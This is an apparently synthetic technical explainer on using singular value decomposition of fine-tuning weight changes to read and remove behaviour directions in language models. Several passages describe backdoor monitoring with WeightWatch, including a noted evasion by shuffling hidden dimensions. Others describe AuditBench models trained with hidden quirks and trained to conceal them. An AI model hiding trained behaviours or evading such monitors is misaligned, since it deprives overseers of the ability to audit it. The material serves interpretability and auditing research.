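# Singular value decomposition of fine-tuning weight changes: reading and removing the directions that carry behaviour

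## What does a singular value decomposition of a weight change compute?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the network. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller body of data, such as chat transcripts or refusals of dangerous requests. This usually changes the numbers in the matrices but not the model's architecture, so anyone with both versions can subtract an old matrix from the new one to get the full change that fine-tuning made to it.

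That record is hard to read because a single matrix can hold tens of millions of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds something along one direction in its output. If a handful of the largest pieces carried whatever the fine-tune taught, an analyst could inspect them to learn what a model's makers trained it to do, or delete them to undo it, without seeing the training data. This would be useful because developers often publish weights but keep the training data private. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduces a monitoring method of this kind, named WeightWatch. It reports that the sharing site Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tunes of one model, Llama-2 7B, in July 2025.

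### From two models to a list of components

A linear layer takes a vector x and returns Wx. Give the same x to the layer before and after fine-tuning, subtract, and the result is

W_tuned x − W_base x = ΔW x, where ΔW = W_tuned − W_base.

ΔW is the weight delta. The base model here is the fine-tuned model's immediate predecessor, which may itself be a chat model. If a model has been fine-tuned twice, subtracting the original pre-trained weights gives a delta that mixes the changes from both rounds.

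The equation assumes that the layer's input is the same before and after fine-tuning. In a running network, earlier layers have changed too, so this layer receives x + δ instead of x, and its output changes by ΔW(x + δ) + W_base δ. The second term comes from the base weights acting on the shift δ, so no decomposition of this layer's ΔW will show it.

SVD writes the delta as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

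Each term is a singular component. The vector v is its read direction, u its written direction, and σ, the singular value, its strength. All the u's and v's have length one, the read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the written directions. Given an input x, a component takes the dot product of v and x, multiplies it by σ, and scales u by the result, so its output is σ(v·x)u. If x is perpendicular to v, the output is zero, however large σ is. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the component unchanged, which is why *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compares singular vectors by the absolute value of their cosine. For the same reason, the sign of u alone doesn't show whether the fine-tune pushed towards u or away from it, which depends on the sign of v·x.

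Energy share and stable rank measure how evenly the change is spread over the components. A component's energy share is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔW (the squared Frobenius norm), so the energy share is the component's fraction of the total squared weight change. The stable rank is the same sum divided by σ₁², or one divided by the first component's energy share. It is close to 1 when a single component dominates. Because it depends only on the first component's share, two weight changes with the same stable rank can distribute the rest of their energy very differently. Papers also use other measures with similar names, and values of different measures can't be compared directly.

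Zhong and Raghunathan use a toy case to show why these directions can be meaningful. Suppose gradient descent trains a layer on one fixed input x. Each step changes the matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After many steps the total change is −η(g₁ + g₂ + …)xᵀ, which is a single component. Its read direction is the training input, scaled to length one, and its written direction is the accumulated correction to the output. Real fine-tuning sums such terms over many tokens whose inputs overlap, and the optimiser usually rescales the gradients entry by entry. SVD then returns perpendicular axes of the sum, which need not match any single example or behaviour.

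### Which side touches the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of current language models, keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and after the last layer an unembedding matrix turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) organises its whole account around the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier positions to draw on, its value matrix determines what to take from them, and its output matrix writes the result back to the stream. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It has input matrices that read the stream, a non-linear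 function, and a down-projection matrix that writes back.

So only one side of each matrix lies in the residual stream.

| Matrix | Input | Output | Side in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Normalised residual stream | Vectors inside the attention heads | Read direction v |
| Attention output | Combined results of the heads | Addition to the residual stream | Written direction u |
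| MLP input | Normalised residual stream | Values that feed the non-linear function | Read direction v |
| MLP down-projection | Neuron activations | Addition to the residual stream | Written direction u |

The space a singular vector lies in determines what an analyst can compare it with. Zhong and Raghunathan decompose only the attention output and down-projection matrices, because these write directly to the residual stream. They take the first 20 written directions of each matrix, which gives 40 per layer. The read directions of these matrices lie in the space of head outputs or neurons, where no vocabulary matrix applies.

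The direct test of whether a component fired is v·x. A high similarity between the stream and the component's u is not proof, because another part of the network may also have written along u. On the reading side, matrices receive a normalised version of the stream, in which a learned factor has rescaled each coordinate. Ferrando and colleagues note that these factors can be folded into the following matrix. If full fine-tuning has changed the factors, subtracting the matrices without folding them in misses that part of the change.

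### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let

ΔW = [[1.8, 2.4], [−0.8, 0.6]].

The first row is 3 times (0.6, 0.8), and the second is 1 times (−0.8, 0.6). Those two vectors have length one and are perpendicular, so the decomposition is already visible:

- Component 1 has σ₁ = 3, reads v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and writes u₁ = (1, 0).
- Component 2 has σ₂ = 1, reads v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and writes u₂ = (0, 1).

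The squared singular values are 9 and 1. They sum to 10, as do the squared entries of the matrix. The energy shares are therefore 90% and 10%, and the stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.11. By these measures, the fine-tune's change to the layer is close to rank one.

For the input (−0.8, 0.6), component 1 contributes 3 × (−0.48 + 0.48) = 0, and component 2 contributes 1 × (0.64 + 0.36) = 1 unit along (0, 1). The entire change comes from component 2, which has a tenth of the energy. The input (0.6, 0.8) gives a change of (3, 0), entirely from component 1, and (1, 0) gives (1.8, −0.8), a mixture of both.

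A component's effect therefore depends on both its singular value and how strongly actual inputs line up with its read direction. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, write the average squared output of component i as σᵢ²qᵢ, up to a constant scaling factor, where qᵢ is the average of (vᵢ·x)² over some set of inputs. In the example, component 2 has the larger average squared output once q₂ is more than nine times q₁. This average can understate a component that matters only on rare inputs. A backdoor is a behaviour trained to appear only when a particular trigger is in the input, so its component might have a q near zero on ordinary text and still control the output when the trigger is present.

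Trained models may not resemble the toy example. Tian and colleagues studied 18 fine-tunes of two 8-billion-parameter models (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on code, mathematics and instruction following. For each weight change they built two edited versions with the same Frobenius norm, one keeping the original proportions between singular values and the other making them much more equal. In the median matrix, the first version produced 2.88 times the output energy of the second. Weight changes of equal size therefore had unequal effects. The difference favoured the large components because inputs tended to align better with their read directions, at least on the training examples used for the measurements.

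Output energy at one layer is an imperfect guide to behaviour. The evened-out version had on average less than a tenth of the original update's output energy, but the mean score on the trained task rose from 68.0% to 72.1%. Shrinking each matrix's update to the same energy while keeping its proportions did about as well. Because the updates with less output energy produced better models, neither σ nor σ²q measures how much a component helps.

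### Three interventions

Experiments in this field remove things in three different ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

**Truncation** keeps the k strongest components and adds them back to the base model:

W = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ.

**Component ablation** removes a chosen set S of components from the fine-tuned model and keeps the rest:

W = W_tuned − (the sum of σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ over i in S).

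**Activation orthogonalisation** leaves the weights alone. During inference it subtracts from a running activation a its part along a chosen unit direction u:

a′ = a − (a·u)u.

Truncation and ablation both keep the directions of a weight change and alter only their strengths. Tian and colleagues write any such edit as U diag(t) Vᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the written and read directions and t lists the new strengths. Truncation and ablation set each entry of t to either the old σ or zero. Truncation tests whether the leading components suffice for a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the model needs the removed components. If several components carry a behaviour redundantly, it can survive both edits.

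Orthogonalisation removes everything the stream holds along a direction, including what was there before the fine-tune. Suppose the stream at some position would hold (5, 2) with the base weights, and component 1 of the example adds (3, 0), for a total of (8, 2). Ablating component 1 restores the base model's value, (5, 2). Orthogonalising along u₁ = (1, 0) gives (0, 2), which neither model would have produced, because it also deletes the base model's 5 units. If the behaviour then disappears, the direction mattered, but the fine-tune may not be what made the model use it. Later layers can also write along that direction again. WeightWatch orthogonalises only after the monitor flags an input, and then continues for every token the model generates.

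### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

Truncation has a mathematical justification that the other two lack. The rank of a matrix is the number of its components with non-zero strength. The Eckart–Young theorem (Eckart–Young–Mirsky in its general form) states that the sum of the first k components is the closest matrix to ΔW in Frobenius norm among all matrices of rank k or less. Its distance from ΔW is √(σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …), and it is the unique closest matrix if σₖ > σₖ₊₁. In the 2×2 example, truncation to one component leaves [[1.8, 2.4], [0, 0]], at a distance of 1 from a delta whose norm is √10, about 3.16. This truncation keeps 90% of the energy, but its error is still 32% of the norm, because the relative error is the square root of the fraction of energy discarded.

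The theorem covers only the entries of a matrix, not the inputs, the later layers or the model's behaviour. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (Kumaravelu, Gupta and Srijith, 2026) cites it to support treating singular values as a "direct proxy" for the importance of each component, but that is a further assumption that only experiments can support. The assumption would hold for the average squared output of a single layer if inputs pointed equally in all directions, since every q would then be the same. A version of the theorem for another norm guarantees that, for any input of length one, truncation changes the layer's output by at most σₖ₊₁. In the example that bound is 1, and the input (−0.8, 0.6) reaches it and loses its entire fine-tuned change. How much such a loss affects behaviour depends on the later layers.

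### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the cheap route to an SVD

Full fine-tuning may change every entry of a weight matrix, so ΔW can have as many components as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. An analyst computing ΔW needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, with their hidden dimensions in the same order. Zhong and Raghunathan concede that someone could shuffle the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions to defeat their method, though the suspiciously large weight difference would then reveal the manipulation.

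LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones beside it:

W_tuned = W_base + cBA.

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and c is a fixed scaling factor. Tian and colleagues used r = 16 and c = 2 in their adapters. The weight delta is the product cBA, which has at most r components. If a LoRA adapter with r = 16 changes a matrix along only 16 directions, the limit comes from the chosen r. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so whether its changes are concentrated in a few directions has to be measured.

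The columns of B and the rows of A cannot be interpreted individually, because the same update has infinitely many factorisations. As Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) explain in *W2T*, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product as B and A for any invertible r × r matrix G. The SVD avoids this problem because it depends only on the product.

Nor does one have to multiply the factors out. QR factorisation splits a thin matrix into a part Q with perpendicular columns of length one and a small triangular part R. The procedure then runs:

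1. Factorise B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Form the r × r matrix M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Take its SVD, M = Û Σ V̂ᵀ.
4. Set U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

Because the Q matrices preserve lengths and angles, the result is the exact SVD of BA, and multiplying the singular values by c gives those of ΔW. Energy shares and stable rank do not depend on c. The number of operations grows as (d_out + d_in)r² + r³, where d_out and d_in are the numbers of rows and columns of the full matrix. Up to constant factors, a square matrix of side 4,096 with r = 16 takes about 2 million operations, compared with about 69 billion for a direct decomposition. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) reports that memory use also drops, from several gibibytes per adapter to a few tens of mebibytes.

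### Decomposing the delta or the whole matrix

Some papers apply SVD to the fine-tuned matrix itself and compare its components with those of the original. Their results do not carry over to ΔW, because the fine-tuned matrix still consists mostly of the pre-trained weights. After full fine-tuning of T5-base, a small older language model, on a sentiment task, *LoRA-One* (2025) found that the 32 largest singular values of the pre-trained weights were far larger than those of the delta in every layer. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) tuned LLaMA3-8B on common-sense questions and found that the singular values before and after tuning largely overlapped, apart from some growth among the largest.

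*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found that fine-tuning CLIP, an image-and-text model, hardly changed the singular vectors of its full value-output matrices. But the singular vectors of the weight change mostly matched the new task, as judged by a language model. After training on a flower dataset, for example, the top concepts included "alpine flowers".

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined the whole fine-tuned matrix and found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, introduces "intruder dimensions", high-ranking singular vectors that resemble none in the pre-trained matrix. A strong enough update along a new direction can evidently produce one of the top singular vectors of the whole matrix, but an analyst cannot count on this happening.

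Zhong and Raghunathan also tried monitoring without subtracting the base weights, on five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning. With directions from ΔW, their monitor flagged 99.8% of triggered completions on average, with false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary traffic. With directions from the fine-tuned matrices alone, it caught every triggered completion in two of the models but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% throughout. On the worst of the five, it did no better than flagging at random. They suspect the cause is noise left over from the models' random initialisation, which subtracting the base weights would cancel.

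## How concentrated are fine-tuning updates in a few components?

WeightWatch monitors only the first 20 directions of each matrix, which makes sense if those directions hold something unusual. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, and measurements partly support it. The first components of real updates are much stronger than chance would produce, but in fully fine-tuned models most of the energy usually lies in a long tail of weaker components.

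### Why gradient descent favours a few directions

Let a linear layer compute z = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The entry Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through zᵢ, where it is multiplied by xⱼ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢxⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore gxᵀ, which has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of xᵀ.

Zhong and Raghunathan's toy case trains repeatedly on one fixed input x. The error signals g and the loss function may change from step to step, but xᵀ always factors out of the sum of the updates, so the total weight change has a single component.

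Real training has many inputs, since every token of every text supplies its own x. The sum of the terms gₖxₖᵀ can then reach full rank, but it can still be concentrated. Write each input as a part m that all inputs share plus an individual part eₖ:

Σ gₖxₖᵀ = (Σ gₖ)mᵀ + Σ gₖeₖᵀ.

The first term is a single component, however many tokens there are. If the error signals mostly point the same way, as they might when every example requires the same change of tone, this term grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The second term grows only with the square root of that number if its parts are unrelated. The update then has one strong component and many weak ones. If the error signals point in conflicting directions, Σgₖ stays small and the first term no longer dominates. By this rough reasoning, training on one narrow behaviour should give a more concentrated update than training on many.

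The toy case also assumes that x stays the same. While earlier layers are learning, the same text produces a slightly different x at each step, so the sum gains extra directions.

The optimiser can also change the rank of an update. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. A gradient that is a single outer product still has rank 1 after this, although its read direction becomes the signs of x instead of x itself. A sum of two outer products may not keep its rank. For example, a square gradient whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ has rank 2 at any size, because each entry is a row term plus a column term. Its signs are +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it, and that matrix has full rank.

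The Muon optimiser flattens the spectrum on purpose by making the singular values of each step nearly equal. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which LoRA adapters trained with Muon used nearly all the directions their rank allowed. The spectrum of a fine-tuning update therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

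### Strong first components and a long tail

A rank measure means little without a baseline from a matrix that has no structure. The stable rank of a random matrix with m rows and n columns is close to mn/(√m + √n)², or n/4 if the matrix is square. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 1,024, and its first component holds about 0.1% of the energy.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, made this comparison for full fine-tunes of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. The training data were instructions with answers, Python code, Wikipedia articles, or Wikipedia articles with each article's words scrambled. Altaf also fine-tuned the Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations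 of the same model.

The table gives averages over the 168 attention and MLP matrices of the Qwen model. The first three numeric columns are percentages of the maximum possible rank.

| Matrix | Components above 1% of the largest | Components needed for 90% of energy | Stable rank | First component's energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 97.3% | 54.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2% | 53.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
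| Code update | 97.5% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Scrambled-text update | 94.1% | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 96.6% | 53.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Pre-trained weights | 97.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The instruction update has 97.3% of full rank when measured by counting components above a threshold, close to the 99.6% for noise. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The measures differ because the count weights every component above the threshold equally, while stable rank depends on the first component's share of the energy. Much of the disagreement in the literature over whether updates are "low-rank" or "nearly full-rank" may come from using different measures.

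Without its first component, the instruction update still has a stable rank of 12.6% of the maximum, compared with 44.0% for noise, so a single outlier does not explain the concentration. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Even so, the energy is far less concentrated than in the theoretical argument, where the update has a single component. The first component holds only 4% of the energy, and reaching 90% takes more than half of all components.

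### The rank cap of LoRA

Some updates are much more concentrated. AuditBench is a collection of 56 model organisms, all LoRA adapters, each trained to have one hidden quirk and then trained further not to confess it. One adapter, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned from synthetic documents to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Most of this adapter's matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2, so their first component holds at least half the energy.

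Part of the contrast with full fine-tuning follows from the adapter's limited rank. An adapter with r = 16 has at most 16 components, so the first must hold at least 1/16 of the energy, or 6.25%, which is already more than the 4.2% in Altaf's instruction update. But the rank limit alone does not explain a stable rank below 2, because the product of two random factors with r = 16 and a side of 4,096 has a stable rank above 12. The rest must come from something in the training, whether the data, the optimiser or the way LoRA updates its two factors. Altaf trained no adapters and AuditBench has no full fine-tunes, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

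### Narrow and broad data

The AuditBench result fits the idea that narrow training produces concentrated updates. An adapter from another project, trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning), has much higher stable ranks. But the number of behaviours cannot be the only factor, because within AuditBench, adapters trained on synthetic documents tend to have lower stable ranks than those trained on chat transcripts, even though both kinds are trained on the same set of quirks.

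Controlled comparisons give the idea less support. In Altaf's experiments, instructions, Wikipedia and code produced nearly the same concentration in the Qwen model. Scrambled text produced by far the highest concentration, with 9.0% of the energy in the first component for Qwen and 21.0% for SmolLM2. Scrambling preserves word frequencies but destroys word order, so the models had little else to learn. Perhaps the error signals agreed for that reason. Whatever the cause, a dominant component need not mean that a fine-tune taught the model anything an auditor would care about.

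The amount of training also affects concentration. The code runs took about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,850 for the instruction runs. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the Qwen update's stable rank rose from 9.4% to about 11.4% of the maximum. Repeating a run with a new random seed and data sample changed the stable rank by about 0.1 percentage points at most. Two fine-tunes can therefore differ in concentration because one was trained for longer, whatever their content.

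### Supervised and reinforcement training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, whereas reinforcement learning has it generate answers and rewards the good ones. Liu and colleagues compared the two by training rank-16 adapters on mathematics problems for eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the energy shares. It equals 1 when one component has all the energy and 16 when all sixteen have equal amounts.

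Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the effective rank fell during training at all four learning rates tested, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³. Under supervised training, it fell at the lowest and highest rates but began to rise after about 25 steps at the two intermediate rates. Those two rates also gave the best scores in the models that supervised training improved.

To find the cause, they changed one method into the other step by step. Replacing the reference solutions with the model's own correct solutions made no qualitative difference. They then subtracted the average reward of all answers to the same problem, which gave wrong answers negative weight and correct ones less positive weight, and the effective rank fell at every learning rate. Adding the remaining parts of GRPO, including fresh sampling during training, did not change this pattern.

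This is a little surprising, because a shared signal should favour concentration, and subtracting an average cancels much of the signal that a problem's answers have in common. Liu and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which consistent learning strengthens a few directions in proportion to the learning rate, while gradient noise spreads energy among directions in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Subtracting the average weakens the spreading more than the strengthening. The model uses plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam, so the explanation is plausible but not established for the real adapters.

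Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also produces a strong first component and a long tail, though the first component does not hold most of the energy. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a notably large first singular value, followed by a rapid drop and then a slow, almost linear decline.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning typically left 70% or more of the weights unchanged, compared with 5–15% for supervised training, and that the updates still had over 99% of full rank. An update can be sparse without being low-rank, just as a diagonal matrix is almost entirely zeros but can have full rank. Numerical precision may have affected both figures. Many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant bits, so a small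 enough change is lost to rounding. In Altaf's first round of experiments, which stored weights in bf16, 77–98% of them never changed. Rounding also adds many weak components to the update, which inflate any count of directions.

The most diffuse result for reinforcement learning comes from subtracting one trained model from another, instead of subtracting their base model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. A loose reward accepted programs that passed tests on small inputs, while a strict one also required them to handle large inputs in time. When the researchers decomposed the difference between the two models, the top 10 singular values explained only 10–19% of the variance (the same quantity as energy), and even the top 20% of components explained less than 80% in every type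 of matrix.

That is still well above noise. In a random square matrix of side 4,096, the ten strongest components would hold just under 1% of the energy. More importantly, the subtraction is between two reward-trained models, not between one of them and the base model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so any component their updates share cancels out, while their unrelated noise adds up. If each update consisted of the same single component with 20% of the energy and independent noise with the other 80%, the difference would contain only noise. Zheng and colleagues' figures therefore describe how the two models differ, and each model's update from the starting checkpoint could be considerably more concentrated.

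### Singular values of the full weights

Another group of studies decomposes the full matrices before and after fine-tuning and seems to reach contradictory conclusions. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* found that, as the largest singular values of Llama 3 8B grew, the top singular vectors became nearly perpendicular to those that held the same positions before tuning, while the lower-ranked ones hardly moved. The paper concludes that new knowledge enters through a low-dimensional subspace. These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that intruder dimensions appear under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. However, comparing vectors by position can mislead, because two components that swap ranks each get a similarity of zero even though both directions remain.

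*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* reports the opposite for a range of language and vision models. The leading singular vectors stayed close to their old directions, and in most models the singular values barely changed. The vectors were most stable when the largest singular value of ΔW was small compared with that of the original weights. They could also remain stable under a large update if it pointed along the old directions. The Llama run may have changed the weights more, or in directions less aligned with the existing weights.

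Two papers from overlapping groups emphasise the rotation of singular directions. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a card game, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. Singular values in the attention matrices changed by no more than about 0.005. The angles between old and new singular directions ranged from about 25–30° to nearly 90°, with almost identical curves for both training methods. The paper attributes the larger angles to the weaker directions. But it measures principal angles, which are sorted from smallest to largest by construction, so the rising curve does not show which directions turned most.

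In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) compared how changes in singular values and singular vectors affect performance. They trained models to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24, counting every picture card as 10, then tested them with jacks, queens and kings counting as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy on the changed rules peaked early in supervised training and then declined. Replacing the final supervised model's singular values with those of the early checkpoint barely changed accuracy, while replacing its singular vectors changed accuracy substantially.

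This is weaker evidence than it looks that directions matter more than strengths, because the two edits are very unequal in size. If fine-tuning hardly changed the singular values, restoring them hardly changes the matrix, while restoring all the vectors nearly recreates the old one. The partial restorations are more informative. In the Llama model, restoring the top 768 vectors or the last 1,024 recovered some accuracy on the changed rules, but partial restoration had little effect on the Qwen model.

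None of these results settles how concentrated ΔW is, because the singular values of the full weights can stay the same whether the update is confined to one component or spread equally over all of them. For example, the singular values of the identity matrix are all 1. Reflecting it across one direction u gives I − 2uuᵀ, while pairing up the coordinates and rotating each pair by the same small angle gives a rotation matrix. Both new matrices still have singular values of 1, but ΔW is the single component −2uuᵀ in the first case and has equally strong components in the second.

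A nearly unchanged effective rank does not show that a fine-tune had little effect. Altaf added a random update, equal in size to a real post-training update, to a model's weights. The effective rank of the weights stayed almost the same, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60% to 5%.

### What the spectrum leaves out

The singular values of ΔW measure the strength of each component but not the directions it reads and writes. Replacing all of those directions with other perpendicular sets leaves the singular values unchanged. Reversing the sign of the update also leaves them unchanged, even though adding −ΔW to the base model pushes every layer's output the opposite way.

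Altaf ran DPO on one model with real preferences, and again with a random half of the preference labels flipped, which left nothing consistent to learn. The first component held 5.8% of the energy in one run and 5.7% in the other, and the directions were the same. The preference strength was modest, but in this setting the run with meaningful labels could not be distinguished from the other by its spectrum or directions.

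The difference between two models can have a plausible spectrum even if neither model descends from the other. The published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B was unrelated to the main published version of its base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. Their difference still had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% that Altaf measured against what appears to be the true predecessor. Analysts should therefore compare the two models' weights directly before interpreting a decomposition of their difference.

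Inferring a component's role from its size is risky. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* proposes that the first component switches on reasoning while the weaker ones handle safety and robustness. Testing this requires changing the model, as *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) does by adding only the first component of each matrix's update to the base model.

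Zheng and colleagues did intervene, but only by exchanging whole layers between their two models. The squared difference between the models was spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63, with layers 24 to 36 only mildly above average. Yet exchanging layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, produced about half the difference in how often programs ran out of time. Exchanging layers 16 to 47 produced all of it, and exchanging the first and last 16 layers had almost no effect.

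## Can the components be read as words from the vocabulary?

Vocabulary projection interprets a singular vector by comparing it with the embeddings of the model's tokens and listing the tokens that match best. The singular vector is an unlabelled list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, whereas each embedding is labelled by its token. The method needs neither the training data nor a run of the model, so it takes less computation than any other way of interpreting a component. The evidence suggests that it can work, mostly in late layers, but that even a very important component can yield no readable words.

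### The procedure

Take a component σuvᵀ of a matrix's weight delta.

1. Pick the side that lies in the residual stream: v for matrices that read from the stream, u for those that write to it.
2. Multiply that direction by the unembedding matrix, which has one row eₖ for each token k. For a written direction, this gives every token a score eₖ·u.
3. List the highest-scoring tokens, perhaps 20 of them.
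4. List the lowest-scoring tokens too, since these are the highest-scoring ones for −u.

A component adds au to the stream, where u is the written direction and a = σ(v·x). If we ignore the final normalisation and any effect through later layers, this changes the model's output score for token k by a times the token's score for that direction, eₖ·u. The tokens in the top list become more likely when a is positive and those in the bottom list when a is negative, so which list applies depends on the input x.

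For a read direction, the score eₖ·v measures how strongly the component would respond if the stream held token k's embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output. In models with separate matrices, scoring v against the input embeddings shows which input tokens would trigger the component, and scoring it against the unembedding shows which intermediate predictions would.

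The scores also depend on the lengths of the embeddings. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with the embeddings "yes" (2, 0), "sure" (1.5, 1), "no" (−2, 0.5) and "river" (0, 3). The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives them scores of 1.2, 1.7, −0.8 and 2.4. "River" ranks above "sure" because its embedding is longer, even though "sure" is closer to the direction in angle, with a cosine of 0.94 against 0.80. A token with an unusually long embedding can therefore appear in many unrelated lists.

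### Why the transpose replaces the pseudo-inverse

Written directions need no further justification, because multiplying by the unembedding matrix is what the model itself does at the end. Read directions are less straightforward. The component computes v·h, where h is the stream, and the analyst wants to express this as an interaction between tokens. Let E be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, so that Eh holds the token scores of the stream. If E⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E, then E⁺E is the identity, and

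v·h = ((E⁺)ᵀv)·(Eh).

By this equation, the exact token weights of the read direction are (E⁺)ᵀv. Step 2 uses Ev instead, which amounts to replacing E⁺ with the transpose Eᵀ.

The reason is that people read only the largest entries in a list of 50,000 tokens. The equation holds only when every entry is included, and the largest entries of (E⁺)ᵀv may account for little of the total. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-2 medium in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They projected 300 random vectors, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection, and checked how well these reproduced the original dot products. The agreement score was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse.

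The transpose would be exact, up to a constant factor, if the embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, but they are not. The pseudo-inverse worked better for much longer lists. It also seemed better for most list lengths in GPT-2 large, but its results varied so much that Dar and colleagues still recommend the transpose. The short lists that people read are therefore approximate, and their accuracy varies between models.

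### Why an update should contain readable words

There is a theoretical reason to expect words in a weight change. As the toy case of gradient descent showed, each training token adds an outer product of the layer's input and an error signal. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, worked out what the error signal contains when a language model learns to predict a target token t. Let p̂ₖ be the probability that the model gives to token k. Ignoring normalisation, gradient descent pushes the final state of the stream along

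eₜ − Σ p̂ₖeₖ,

which is the embedding of the target minus the average embedding that the model expected. The target's own coefficient is 1 − p̂ₜ. The other tokens have negative coefficients that add up to the same amount, but these are usually spread over many tokens, so the target dominates.

Residual connections carry this vector back to every earlier layer. In the down-projection matrix, which writes to the stream, the update moves the output towards the target's embedding. In the MLP input matrix, which reads from the stream, the update adds or subtracts copies of the state that the layer received. Katz and colleagues call these two changes "imprint and shift". In their example, a single update trains a model to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The state imprinted on the input matrix projects to "team", and the down-projection's output moves towards "Paris".

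A full fine-tune adds up many such terms. The sum of eₜ − Σ p̂ₖeₖ over all tokens measures how the words in the training data differ from those the model would have predicted. The terms largely cancel where the model's predictions were already right on average. If the data make a chat model begin far more of its answers with "Sorry", the terms for that word don't cancel, and some written directions should point towards it.

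This argument is strongest for the last layers. An earlier layer receives the same vector through the residual connections, but it also receives error signals passed back through the layers in between, which may not resemble any token. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling can distort the directions.

### Sentiment words in a fine-tuned GPT-2

Dar and colleagues introduced this way of reading a fine-tune. They trained the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 base to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones and projected individual vectors from each difference, such as the change in one neuron's input weights, onto the vocabulary. They did not use SVD.

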